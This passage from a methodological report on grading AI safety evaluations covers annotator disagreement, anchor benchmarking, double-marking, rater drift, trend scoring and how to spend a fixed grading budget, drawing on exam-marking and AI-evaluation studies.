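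The subject and the type of question probably matter more than any of these choices. Rhead and colleagues used data from seeds to estimate how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that senior examiners' marks would have produced. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the chance of receiving the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95. A grade other than the definitive one isn't necessarily wrong, because other marks can be legitimate too. Rhead and colleagues point out that the probabilities would be somewhat higher if those marks counted.

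### Error or legitimate disagreement

People have long disagreed about whether an answer can have several legitimate scores. Exam boards' monitoring systems treat a mark as an error if it differs from the definitive mark by more than the tolerance. Wiseman, by contrast, wanted examiners who would notice different merits in the same composition. Many researchers who study annotators, the people who label data for AI, now take a similar view. According to *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm from AI, these researchers see disagreement as information about the annotators, the task and the context, and think they should preserve and model it.

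Expert graders don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate. The paper attributes this to differences in their professional frameworks and values, so more training on the same rubric would probably not have helped much.

Annotators may also care about things the rubric leaves out. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues collected 5,372 comments from 637 people who rated the harmfulness of AI-generated images. The task listed categories such as violence and bias, but people also wrote about distorted faces, or red paint that looked like blood. Some mentioned fear even when commenting on images they had not judged harmful. An evaluator could reasonably decide that a badly drawn face isn't a safety problem, but needs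 to say so in the rubric, because otherwise some graders will count it and others won't.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful way to sort these cases. It distinguishes annotators who misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, those who interpret an ambiguous policy differently, and those who hold different values. A majority vote treats all three the same way, but each needs a different response. Training and quality control address mistakes, clearer wording addresses ambiguity, and a difference in values calls for a discussion about whose view the policy should follow.

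To distinguish annotators' mistakes from gaps in the policy, Oesterling and colleagues used 350 conversations that 123 people had each labelled. They fitted a set of simple rules to each person's labels, such as "unsafe if the model changes the subject after a false claim", and compared these with rules fitted to experts' labels. Some people had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because the user said something harmful, although the task was to judge the model's response. Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such responses safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

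When researchers made one simulated annotator ignore weapons and another ignore drugs, the method recovered these differences. Its rules are still approximations that matched language-model annotators' labels between 71% and 83% of the time, so a rule may reflect a coincidence in the data instead of a person's reasoning. It is safer to treat the rules as suggestions about which answers to discuss with graders.

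Neither position on disagreement works for everything. Whether a laboratory plan would succeed is a question of fact, but what counts as offensive partly depends on the reader. What counts as "meaningful help" depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The textbook reading is better for estimating how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do, while the other reading suits a test of whether the model follows a policy of not assisting at all. The organiser can choose between them and shouldn't leave the choice to whichever grader receives the answer.

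### Forcing a single answer

A grader may also see both readings but have no way to record both. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual "forced choice", where a rater must pick one label, with a "response set", where the rater ticks every label that could reasonably apply.

When raters must choose one label, their votes don't show whether they would also have accepted the other, and this can't be recovered afterwards. Suppose 40% of raters call a comment toxic and 60% call it not toxic. If all of them are certain, 40% think "toxic" is a reasonable label. But if 30% of the "not toxic" raters would also have accepted "toxic", the share is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 58%. A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would keep this one in the first case and remove it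 in the second, although the votes are identical.

Whether people give forced choices or response sets can change which autograder looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last when the judges were compared with people's forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

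The judges gave both kinds of rating, but the human data contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues therefore modelled the human response sets, trying a range of assumptions about how often people would have accepted the other label. The result shows that the ranking can reverse under plausible assumptions, but how often it does so with real graders is still unknown.

Their main remedy, which takes little effort, is to add a "maybe" option to the rubric and tell raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Without that instruction, some raters will use "maybe" because they are tired or undecided. For existing data, collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. The approach covers scales with separate options but not continuous ones. On the scale in the running example, a grader could tick both 3 and 7,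 which would expose the ambiguity even when only one person grades the answer.

### Agreement that varies with the model

Ambiguity also depends on what the graders are grading. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to eight models and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the responses were. The five-point scale was fairly vague. A 2 meant "minor, negligible impact", and a 3 meant noticeable harm, manageable with some effort. The table shows agreement for five of the models. AC2, an agreement statistic, is less distorted than alpha by very lopsided ratings.

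| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Ford and colleagues conclude that some models produce responses whose harmfulness is inherently ambiguous. The same team of 12 annotators rated Qwen Omni and GPT-5 on the same prompts, so a change of graders can't explain the gap in alpha between the two models. But lopsided ratings probably explain much of it. Annotators agreed exactly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often than on Qwen Omni, yet Claude's alpha was far lower, as one would expect if most of its responses were rated at the bottom of the scale.

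When annotators disagreed, it was usually by one step, and most often between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". These disagreements matter because the study also reports how often an attack produced any harmful content, and that figure depends on this boundary. An evaluator who found good agreement on last year's model should measure it again on the new one and check where on the scale the disagreements fall.

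### Choosing between pairs

Comparative judgement avoids scoring altogether. A grader sees two outputs side by side and decides which is better, or in a safety evaluation which is more dangerous. After many such choices by many graders, a statistical model places all the outputs on one scale. In the common Bradley-Terry model, if outputs A and B have positions a and b on the scale, then:

chance that A wins = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

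When two outputs at the same position on the scale are compared, each wins half the time. An output one unit higher than the other wins 73% of the time. A grader's severity doesn't affect the result, because a grader who would take a mark off both outputs still prefers the same one.

Ofqual tested the method on history essays in *Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin), using 60 answers to each of three questions and 12 to 15 examiners per question. The examiners compared pairs of answers online and, in a separate task, ranked all 60 with the help of six or seven anchors. Instead of the mark scheme, they used a "construct map", a diagram of the qualities a good answer should have. Other examiners had already marked the answers in the usual way, though a few people took part in both studies.

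The three methods produced similar results. The order from paired comparisons had an average correlation of 0.85 with the order from marking and 0.90 with the order from anchored ranking. All three methods predicted candidates' marks on their other history paper about equally well, with average correlations of 0.56 to 0.58. Individual examiners who ranked answers with anchors agreed with the principal examiner no better than those who marked (0.59 against 0.57).

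The comparisons had an internal reliability of almost 0.9, while the correlations between individual examiners' marks were just over 0.5. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first describes a scale built from everyone's judgements and the others describe single examiners. Holmes and colleagues report an earlier study in which Benton and Gallacher took ordinary marks from 17 examiners and used them to work out which essay would have won each comparison. These simulated choices predicted results on other tests at least as well as real ones did. Benton and Gallacher concluded that comparative judgement is essentially a form of multiple marking, so most of its advantage comes from pooling many people's views.

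Comparative judgement doesn't remove the vagueness either. If graders choose between the textbook answer in the running example and one that adds a single minor but new fact, the two camps will tend to choose differently. The model will then place the two outputs close together, which hides the ambiguity much as an average does. A ranking also has no threshold, so the most dangerous of 1,000 answers may still be harmless. To set one, evaluators would need to include anchors whose danger they had already established. It would also be harder to explain an output's rank. The method may be more useful as an occasional check on the rubric. If experts' choices and graders' scores put the outputs in clearly different orders, the rubric may be rewarding the wrong things.

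### When to change the rubric

Disagreement by itself doesn't show whether the grader or the rubric is at fault. The pattern usually does.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One grader differs from the rest on many kinds of answer | Severity, or a misunderstanding of the task | Adjust the scores or retrain the grader |
| A grader gives the same answer a different score on another day | Inconsistency | Retrain or replace the grader |
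| Graders form two groups on one kind of answer, and each repeats their own score later | Ambiguous wording | Choose a reading and rewrite the criterion |
| Most graders miss an anchor in the same direction | Wrong definitive mark, or wording that doesn't support it | Have the seniors reread both |
| The groups remain after everyone agrees on what the words mean | Different values, or facts that nobody knows | Make a policy decision or find better evidence, and meanwhile report both results |

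Two scores per answer are seldom enough to recognise these patterns. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), a study of doctors' judgements of AI health advice, had exactly two graders in 94.1% of its cases, so most disagreements had no majority. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the study couldn't separate a doctor's settled view from a passing mood. An organiser can address both problems by having the whole team score perhaps 20 disputed answers and rescore a few of them some weeks later.

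In the running example, if the rubric is clear and the definitive mark is right, a grader misses an anchor by more than 2 marks about 9% of the time. Four or more of the ten graders would do so on the same anchor less than 1% of the time. An organiser who sees this happen should suspect the anchor or the rubric before retraining the graders.

After the rubric changes, rescoring only the answers on which graders disagreed misses many of the errors. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 double-marked answers resemble the textbook one. Graders will disagree on about 22 of them because they read the rubric differently. They will agree on the other 18, giving about nine a 3 and nine a 7. If the organiser decides that textbook information doesn't count, the nine agreed 7s are all wrong, and nobody has a reason to check them.

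When a criterion changes, the organiser has to rescore every answer it could apply to. This is much easier if graders scored each criterion separately, because only one of those scores has to change. If it isn't clear how many answers the change affects, regrading a random sample of the undisputed ones will help. If none of 50 regraded answers gets a different score, probably fewer than 6% of all the undisputed answers would.

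The anchors should be checked first, because their definitive marks may rest on the old reading of the rubric. Any warning a grader received for disagreeing with one of those marks should be reconsidered. Any autograder should be checked against the new human scores, and if it learned the old reading, it has to score the affected answers again. Graders should try the revised wording on answers they haven't seen.

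Scores for earlier models need the same treatment if anyone still compares them with scores for new ones. Otherwise a model that gives the same textbook answers as its predecessor could appear 4 marks safer on each answer.

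## When graders' standards drift

Scores for an old model and a new one can stop being comparable even if the rubric stays the same, because the graders applying it change. In a series of average scores, this looks the same as a change in the models.

### Three kinds of drift

Suppose the ten graders in the running example score a model in March, and the team scores it again in September. The average falls from 5.0 to 4.7, although the answers are no worse. One grader may have become 3 marks stricter (individual drift). All ten may have become 0.3 marks stricter (common drift). Or three graders may have been replaced by people who are a mark stricter on average (membership drift). Each change would lower the average by 0.3, but the first calls for retraining one person, while the others call for adjusting many people's scores.

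The table shows what each method can detect. Its last column refers to trend scoring, in which the current team re-marks some old answers.

| Change | Double-marking | Anchors | Trend scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader drifts | Yes, if pairs rotate | Yes, with enough seeds | Only with many re-marks from that grader |
| The whole team drifts together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Members leave and join | Only if old and new members' work overlaps | Yes | Yes, but mixed up with common drift |

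If both graders in a double-marking pair become 0.5 marks more lenient, the difference and correlation between their scores don't change. An organiser who watches only the agreement rate won't detect the shift.

Anchors reveal the shift because the definitive marks stay fixed when the team's standards change. Five seeds per grader are too few to judge one person, but ten graders produce 50 seed scores. The random error in the average of all 50 is 1.0 / √50, or about 0.14 marks, so a team that is 0.5 marks too lenient is easy to detect if the definitive marks are right.

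A change in the team's standards partway through the project is harder to detect. The organiser would have to compare the first 25 seed scores with the last 25, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.28 marks, so a shift of 0.5 could easily be chance. This is a reason to grade answers from both models in random order over the same weeks whenever possible, so that any drift affects both equally.

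### How much examiners drift

Exam researchers have mostly found that individuals drift while the group as a whole changes little. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay raters on California's Golden State Examination in five successive periods. The raters drifted towards the group's mean. During scoring, team leaders received feedback on severity to pass on to the raters. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, probably because the leaders' behaviour contaminated it, so the study can't show whether feedback prevents drift.

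When graders move towards the team's average, they agree more, which makes the team look better, but they may be converging on the wrong standard. Some of the apparent movement may also be due to chance, because a grader who looked severe in the first period partly through bad luck will tend to look less severe in the next.

Graders can drift in accuracy and in how they use the scale, as well as in severity. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, analysed ratings from the 2002 Advanced Placement English Literature exam, which American pupils take for university credit. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale. For example, a grader could gradually stop giving 9s and 10s but give more 7s in place of 5s, leaving their average unchanged.

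*Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition Examination* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes an exam in which each essay normally received a single rating, leaving no second scores to compare. Before scoring began, a panel of very experienced readers chose benchmark essays and agreed on their ratings. Readers then received copies of these essays during live scoring. The shared essays made it possible to compare readers who otherwise had no work in common, so a small set of anchors served part of the purpose of double-marking.

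*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report, measured drift in the marking of England's 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds, using checks for which an expert panel had set the true marks. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers began 0.4 marks too severe and new markers 0.9 marks too severe. By the fifth check, the experienced markers had become about a quarter of a mark more lenient and the new ones about half a mark, which brought both groups closer to the true marks. Most other changes were not statistically significant.

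So drift can be an improvement, though it still distorts comparisons between early and late marks. A new marker who starts 0.9 marks too severe and ends 0.4 too severe will give half a mark more to the same work at the end. These figures may not describe ordinary marking, because the markers knew which scripts were checks and could lose their jobs over them. The checks were also meant to remove poor markers, so part of the average change might come from severe markers leaving.

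Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that markers' accuracy in England's national tests changed little over time. Novices, experienced markers and team leaders followed similar patterns, although individual markers' accuracy varied significantly from one time to another.

The largest data set comes from checks that were hidden from raters. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022) covers 644,670 scores that 1,329 American raters gave to expert-scored answers. These answers made up 5% of the work, and two raters independently scored another 15% of answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, raters were on average 0.15 points from the expert score. Their collective accuracy didn't change over the scoring period, but individuals' accuracy varied significantly from day to day.

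The study measured only the size of each error, not its direction, so a team could have drifted from slightly severe to slightly lenient with no change in its measured accuracy. Even so, day-to-day variation is a good reason not to have one grader score all of model A's outputs on Monday and all of model B's on Tuesday.

Drift from year to year matters more for comparing models. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises work by its researchers Palermo, Bunch and Ridge on three annual rounds of a test used in several US states. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable, and scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The net effect on pupils' scores was less than one point on scales with ranges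 of 432 to 582 points.

This is probably partly because a pupil's score combines many questions and traits, so drifts in opposite directions partly cancel. When a safety evaluation reports a single score for how much a model helps with a harmful task, drifts can't cancel in this way. If its graders became moderately more lenient, the whole shift would appear in that score.

Safety teams may also change more between rounds than exam boards' teams. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English-language exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency varied over time, so one year's figures were a poor guide to the next. The group became more stable when its members stayed, and less stable when few returned and many newcomers joined. An organiser shouldn't assume that a grader who was 0.6 marks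 too severe last year still is, and should avoid replacing most of the team at once.

### Trend scoring

Trend scoring tests whether a new team marks like the old one. The new graders re-mark a selection of old answers, preferably mixed in with new ones so that they don't know which are which. The old answers haven't changed, so a systematic difference between the old and new scores must come from the graders. Nobody needs to agree on definitive marks first, but the method can't show which standard was right.

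The selection can produce a false result, though. Organisers often choose old answers by their original score, for example by taking equal numbers at each point on the scale. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, a report from the American testing organisation ETS, show what can go wrong with a two-point scale. In their example, the new scores are 1 half the time and 2 half the time, whatever the old score was. Only the selection of 100 old answers varies:

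| Old answers selected | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scored 1, 50 scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 scored 1, 90 scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
| 80 scored 1, 20 scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More lenient |

The new graders behave identically in all three rows, yet an ordinary t-test would find a highly significant change in two of them.

The same thing happens less dramatically with competent graders. In the running example, answers that one grader scores 9 get about 8 on average from another, because part of the 9 is usually error. Suppose a model's answers average 3, as they might if it usually refuses, and the organiser picks equal numbers of answers at every score from 0 to 10 for re-marking. The old scores of these answers average 5, but new graders with the same standard would give them an average of about 3 + 0.75 × 2, or 4.5. The team would appear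 to have become half a mark stricter even though its standard had not changed.

To avoid this, Donoghue and Sgammato compare the new scores with second scores from the original round. For example, they take all the old answers that the first grader gave a 9. If a second grader at the time gave these answers 8.0 on average and the new team gives them 7.5, the standard for such answers has probably become half a mark stricter. They repeat the comparison at each score and combine the results. In simulations with 50 to 1,000 answers, tests of this sort detected drift well and raised slightly fewer false alarms than expected.

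The comparison works only if graders double-marked some of the answers in the original round. An organiser who expects to compare this year's models with next year's should collect some second scores now, because next year's graders can't supply them.

Selecting old answers at random avoids most of the bias, but would include few very dangerous ones. In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) considered reweighting the re-marked answers to match the original mix of scores. This makes the average correct, but the usual significance tests may still be wrong. They also found that selecting answers by their old scores distorts the rate of exact agreement, and noted that the same problems arise when an automated scorer replaces human graders. Someone who tests a new autograder on answers selected this way could mistake the selection bias for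 severity in the autograder.

### Two reviewers and one AI agent

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give an unusually clear example of membership drift in AI evaluation. They studied an agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches. The rubric had nine parts, including latency (how long the agent takes to respond), audio quality and conversation structure. A recording's score on each part was the share of checklist items it passed, and the overall index was the average of the nine scores.

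Reviewer A scored part of every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and scored roughly half of each later batch. A third reviewer scored 47 recordings in one batch. Within the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Batch alone explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

The raw scores therefore suggested that the agent had stopped improving, with a trend of only 0.002 standard deviations per month. After Zhang and Esposito adjusted for the reviewers, the trend was 0.102 standard deviations per month.

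We can calculate the missing improvement from B's share of the work. On 10 August, B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%. Multiplying 0.43 by B's difference of 0.79 shows that B's arrival lowered the batch average by 0.34. Between 9 May, before B joined, and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

B scored latency 1.40 standard deviations below A, but conversation structure only 0.13 below, and the two nearly agreed about frozen video, interruptions and whether sound and picture matched. Zhang and Esposito explain that the gap was large where graders had to judge degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and close to zero where they had to judge whether an event had happened. This is plausible, although 99% of recordings had full marks for freezes, which left little to disagree about. Safety annotators similarly agree more on whether a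 response is a refusal than on how much it helps.

B was more lenient about the most serious faults, flagging critical failures in 2.0% of recordings compared with A's 5.0%. Some of this difference arose because A had also scored the earlier batches, but B still flagged 2.2 percentage points fewer in the batches they shared. B's arrival therefore made the agent look worse on the index and better on critical failures. The raw rate of critical failures fell by 1.16 percentage points per month, but after adjustment the fall was 0.78 points and no longer statistically significant. Subtracting a single number for B's severity from every score would have made one of the two measures less accurate.

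The gap between the reviewers also varied from batch to batch, from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more than chance would easily explain. At least one of them may have drifted, but with only two reviewers and no anchors, it is impossible to tell which. Zhang and Esposito reasonably treat the gap as roughly constant over several months, but warn against assuming this for any single batch.

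The reviewers scored different recordings from the same batches, so if B received harder interviews, some of the 0.79 gap would reflect the interviews instead of B's severity. Each reviewer scored around 100 or more recordings in most shared batches, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, but a systematic difference in how the firm assigned recordings could. Having both reviewers score some of the same recordings would remove this doubt. Zhang and Esposito recommend doing this for a fraction of every batch and keeping at least one reviewer in every batch.

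As a check, Zhang and Esposito looked at A's scores alone, which needed no adjustment for B. These rose by 0.124 standard deviations per month. But A's scores would also have risen if A had gradually become more lenient and the agent had not improved. If B had become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between the two graders would not have changed. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't distinguish this shared drift from improvement in the agent.

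Their outside evidence is a fall of about 10% per month in interview-related support tickets relative to tickets about technical issues. This is consistent with a real improvement, though people's willingness to complain may also have changed. The mix of interviews changed too, with software jobs rising from 17% of the total in March to 27% in May. All the data came from the firm that runs the agent and cover only one product.

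The firm could still test for common drift by mixing some of the March recordings into a current batch and having A score them again, ideally along with some that A had never scored. Safety evaluators can often do the same, since stored answers don't change when the model does. Dangerous answers have no obvious equivalent to support tickets, so safety evaluators need this check more than the firm does.

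### When harmful answers become rare

Graders' standards can drift together when the same change affects all of them. For example, as developers make models safer, graders see fewer harmful answers, which may change what they count as harmful.

Levari and colleagues showed in 2018 how this might happen. In one experiment, people saw dots ranging from blue to purple, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. When blue dots became rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. In other versions, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening once threatening faces became rare, and rejected more ambiguous research proposals as unethical once clearly unethical proposals became rare.

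If safety graders behave like this, borderline answers from a newer, safer model will get worse scores than identical answers from its predecessor, so the results will understate the improvement.

The opposite effect is better established. When people search for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, they tend to say too readily that it isn't there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that studies have raised the share of missed targets from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making targets rarer. The direction of the change seems to depend largely on feedback. People who learn after each judgement whether they were right soon notice that "no" is nearly always correct. Those who get no feedback may instead wonder whether they are saying "no" too often.

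Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested this with medical professionals and novices who looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. At first half the images showed cancerous cells, and later a fifth did. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell cancerous, the experts somewhat less so. Without feedback, neither group changed much. The widening that Levari and colleagues had found didn't appear.

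Other replications are also mixed. According to Lyu and colleagues, the widening is reliable for colours and sounds with no clear dividing line. When people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, one study found this kind of shift, another found a small one and a third found none. "Meaningful help" is perhaps closer to the colours than to the faces, so widening is a real possibility in safety grading. But none of these experiments used long answers from language models, so the size of the effect on such answers is unknown.

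Double-marking won't reveal either effect, because both graders in a pair see the same rare harmful answers. The best check is to repeat a set of borderline anchors at a steady rate throughout the project. If graders give these anchors higher danger scores as harmful answers become rarer, their concept of harm is probably widening. If the scores fall, graders are probably becoming too reluctant to report harm.

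Seeds also change how often graders see harmful answers. If about 2 of a grader's 100 answers are dangerous, adding 5 dangerous seeds raises the share to nearly 7%. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short blocks with many targets, and feedback on them, made people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare. An organiser could similarly start each session with a few harmful practice anchors and their marks. This shouldn't be overdone, because feedback that exaggerated people's misses in a mammography task made them report too many cancers.

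### Anchors that no longer fit

Anchors become outdated even if graders' standards don't drift. An anchor set built from older models' outputs might contain flat refusals and crude instructions, while a newer model writes long answers that decline the request and then discuss most of its parts. Graders can give every old anchor its reference grade and still disagree about the newer answers, so good results on the anchors may be falsely reassuring.

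Double-marking a sample of the new model's answers is a simple way to check whether the anchors cover them. In the running example, two graders differ by more than 2 marks on about 22% of answers. If the same graders still do well on the seeds but differ by that much on 40% of the new model's answers, the anchors probably don't cover those answers. The answers they disagree on are good candidates for new anchors.

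The rubric may also miss some new faults. Zhang and Esposito also looked at recordings of unreleased versions of the interviewing agent. The average score for overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in one four-week period to 3.9 at its lowest, while the scores for the nine parts of the rubric barely moved. Almost all of these scores came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers doesn't explain the fall. Evaluators who use only a checklist could add an overall score or a space for comments, so that graders can report problems nobody foresaw.

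### Refreshing the anchors without breaking the scale

Replacing all the anchors at once would make it impossible to tell whether a later change in scores came from the graders, the new anchors or the model. It is safer to replace some and keep the rest as a link. Suppose the organiser has 25 anchors and wants to replace 10:

1. The senior graders choose candidates from the new model's answers, including borderline ones, and mix them with the 15 anchors that will stay.
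2. Three seniors score the whole mixture blind, without seeing the recorded marks.
3. The organiser compares their scores on the 15 old anchors with the definitive marks.
4. If the two sets of marks match on average, the seniors agree the new anchors' marks in the usual way. If they don't, the seniors have to resolve the difference first.

The third step is needed because seniors drift too. If they now score the old anchors 0.5 marks higher than before, their marks for the new anchors are probably also 0.5 too high on the old scale. They could reread the written reasons for the old marks and score the new anchors again, or the organiser could subtract 0.5 from their marks for the new anchors. With the senior error assumed earlier and three seniors on each occasion, the standard error of this comparison is about 0.13 marks, so a shift of 0.5 would be easy to see.

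The selection effect in trend scoring is small here because each anchor's definitive mark is the average of three seniors' scores. Without any drift, an anchor with a definitive mark of 9 would be marked only about 0.15 marks lower the second time, compared with a full mark lower if the 9 had come from one ordinary grader. As with graders' seeds, the organiser should check high and low anchors separately.

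Memory is a bigger problem, as it is with seeds, because seniors who remember and repeat an anchor's recorded mark will hide their own drift. The organiser can prepare by setting aside a few anchors at the start that nobody uses for training or checking. Seniors who weren't involved the first time could also do the re-marking, although any difference might then reflect their own severity rather than drift.

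Small errors add up if each new set of anchors links only to the one before. With a standard error of 0.13 marks at each refresh, the total standard error after four refreshes is about 0.27 marks, even if every refresh looked fine. Going back to some of the original reserve anchors every few rounds avoids this build-up. The organiser should also record which anchors were in use for each model, so that anyone who later finds a bad definitive mark knows which results it affected.

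A new model may also write answers that are more dangerous than the top anchor. Lowering the old anchors' marks to make room would change the meaning of every earlier score. Adding points above 10 avoids this and lets the new answers score higher than the old ones.

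## What each method costs, and how to spend a fixed number of grades

Experts have to score the anchors before anyone grades a real answer. Double-marking needs no such preparation, but it adds a grade for every answer. Anchors therefore take more work than double-marking in a small evaluation but less in a large one.

### Counting the grades

If every grade costs the same, double-marking N answers costs:

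double-marking = 2N

For anchors, suppose three experts each score 50 candidate anchors (150 grades), each of the ten graders takes a qualifying test of 20 anchors (200 grades), and the organiser adds 5 seeds for every 100 answers:

anchors = 1.05N + 150 + 200 = 1.05N + 350

For the 1,000 answers in the running example, double-marking needs 2,000 grades and anchor benchmarking needs 1,400. The two methods need the same number of grades when 0.95N = 350, where N is the number of answers, so at about 370 answers. Below that, double-marking needs fewer.

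These formulas rest on some generous assumptions: an expert's grade costs no more than anyone else's, every grader passes the qualifying test first time, nobody spends time on discussion, and double-marking never needs an adjudicator. The table relaxes the first and last of these. It shows the number of answers above which anchors are cheaper, depending on what an expert's grade costs and when an expert adjudicates between two graders.

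| Cost of an expert's grade | No adjudication | Adjudication of gaps over 3 marks | Adjudication of gaps over 2 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary grade | 370 | 340 | 300 |
| 3 times as much | 680 | 560 | 400 |
| 5 times as much | 1,000 | 730 | 460 |

When experts are expensive, double-marking has a cost advantage if two ordinary graders can settle every answer between themselves. But with a tolerance of 2 marks, more than a fifth of the answers go to an expert, which cancels much of that advantage.

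Finding good anchors also takes work. If only 2% of answers deserve a 9 or more, someone has to read about 250 to find five of them. Counting each reading as a grade would raise the first figure in the table from 370 to about 630. (An autograder could shorten the search by picking out likely candidates.)

Reusing the anchors for the next model lowers the fixed overhead to 200 grades and the break-even point to about 210 answers if the same graders only retake the qualifying test. But if three experts also rescore the whole anchor set to check for drift, as they should when they replace some of the anchors, the overhead goes back up to 350 grades.

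With 1,400 grades, anchor benchmarking gives the organiser one score per answer and 25 anchor scores per grader (20 from the test and 5 from seeds), which is enough to estimate each grader's severity to within about 0.2 marks. Double-marking uses 2,000 grades and gives a more reliable score for every answer, but it provides no check on mistakes that the whole team shares.

### What a second grade adds to a model's average

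Many evaluations report a model's average score and never use the scores of individual answers. The organiser could then spend the 2,000 grades on 2,000 different answers instead of grading 1,000 answers twice. If B is the total number of grades and k the number of grades per answer, the organiser can cover B / k answers. Leaving severity aside for now, the variance of the average score is:

variance of the average = (4.00 + 1.00 / k) / (B / k) = (4.00 × k + 1.00) / B

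The 4.00 is the variation in quality between answers and the 1.00 is the random error. Increasing k always makes the result larger, so one grade per answer is best, however erratic the graders are. With 2,000 grades, the standard error is 0.050 marks for single grades on 2,000 answers and 0.067 for two grades each on 1,000. A second grade on the same answer reduces the random error, but grading a new answer does that too and also reduces the effect of chance in which answers the evaluation included.

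This assumes new answers are free. If producing a new question and answer costs as much as c grades, a second grade improves the average more than a new question does once c is above 8. It could easily be that high when specialists write each question and revise it over several rounds. Extra answers to existing questions cost almost nothing, but they add less information because a model tends to do well or badly on the same questions each time.

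Grader severity affects the total standard error far more than the choice between single and double grades. With ten graders sharing the work equally, the team's average severity has a standard deviation of 0.6 / √10, or 0.19 marks, under either arrangement. The total standard error is then nearly the same, at 0.196 for single grades and 0.201 for double grades.

When comparing two models, the organiser can remove nearly all of the effect of grader severity by giving each grader the same number of answers from each model. The table shows the standard error of the difference between model A and model B, with 2,000 grades for each model.

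| Grades per model | A different team of ten for each model | The same ten graders for both |
|---|---|---|
| One each on 2,000 answers | 0.277 | 0.071 |
| Two each on 1,000 answers | 0.285 | 0.095 |

Using the same graders for both models reduces the error by two thirds or more and requires no extra grades. This isn't possible when one model was scored last year by different graders, which is when anchors are most useful.

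### Evidence from machine translation

The best test of these predictions with professional graders comes from Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German (15 systems) and Chinese (13 systems). Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned the errors into a score. Three translators rated every translation, so Riley and colleagues could draw different subsets of the ratings and simulate many smaller studies.

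They then asked how often a repeated study would confirm the original, meaning that every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the original came out in the same order. Results were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation and half as many documents.

How translations were assigned to raters mattered even more. When the same translator rated every system's version of a document, the German rankings were about twice as stable as when the simulation assigned translations without this rule. Giving each translator an equal number of translations from every system, but from different documents, also helped a lot, though generally less. This suggests that a rater's severity partly depends on the material. A safety evaluator could use the better arrangement by giving one grader all the models' answers to the same question, with the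 models' names hidden.

The study is limited because it measured only whether rankings repeat, and a repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Its raters were also experts who knew the task well, and no translation had more than three ratings. Riley and colleagues mention earlier work by Graham and colleagues, who used untrained crowd workers and concluded that each item needed at least 15 ratings. But Graham and colleagues needed an accurate score for each item, not a ranking of systems.

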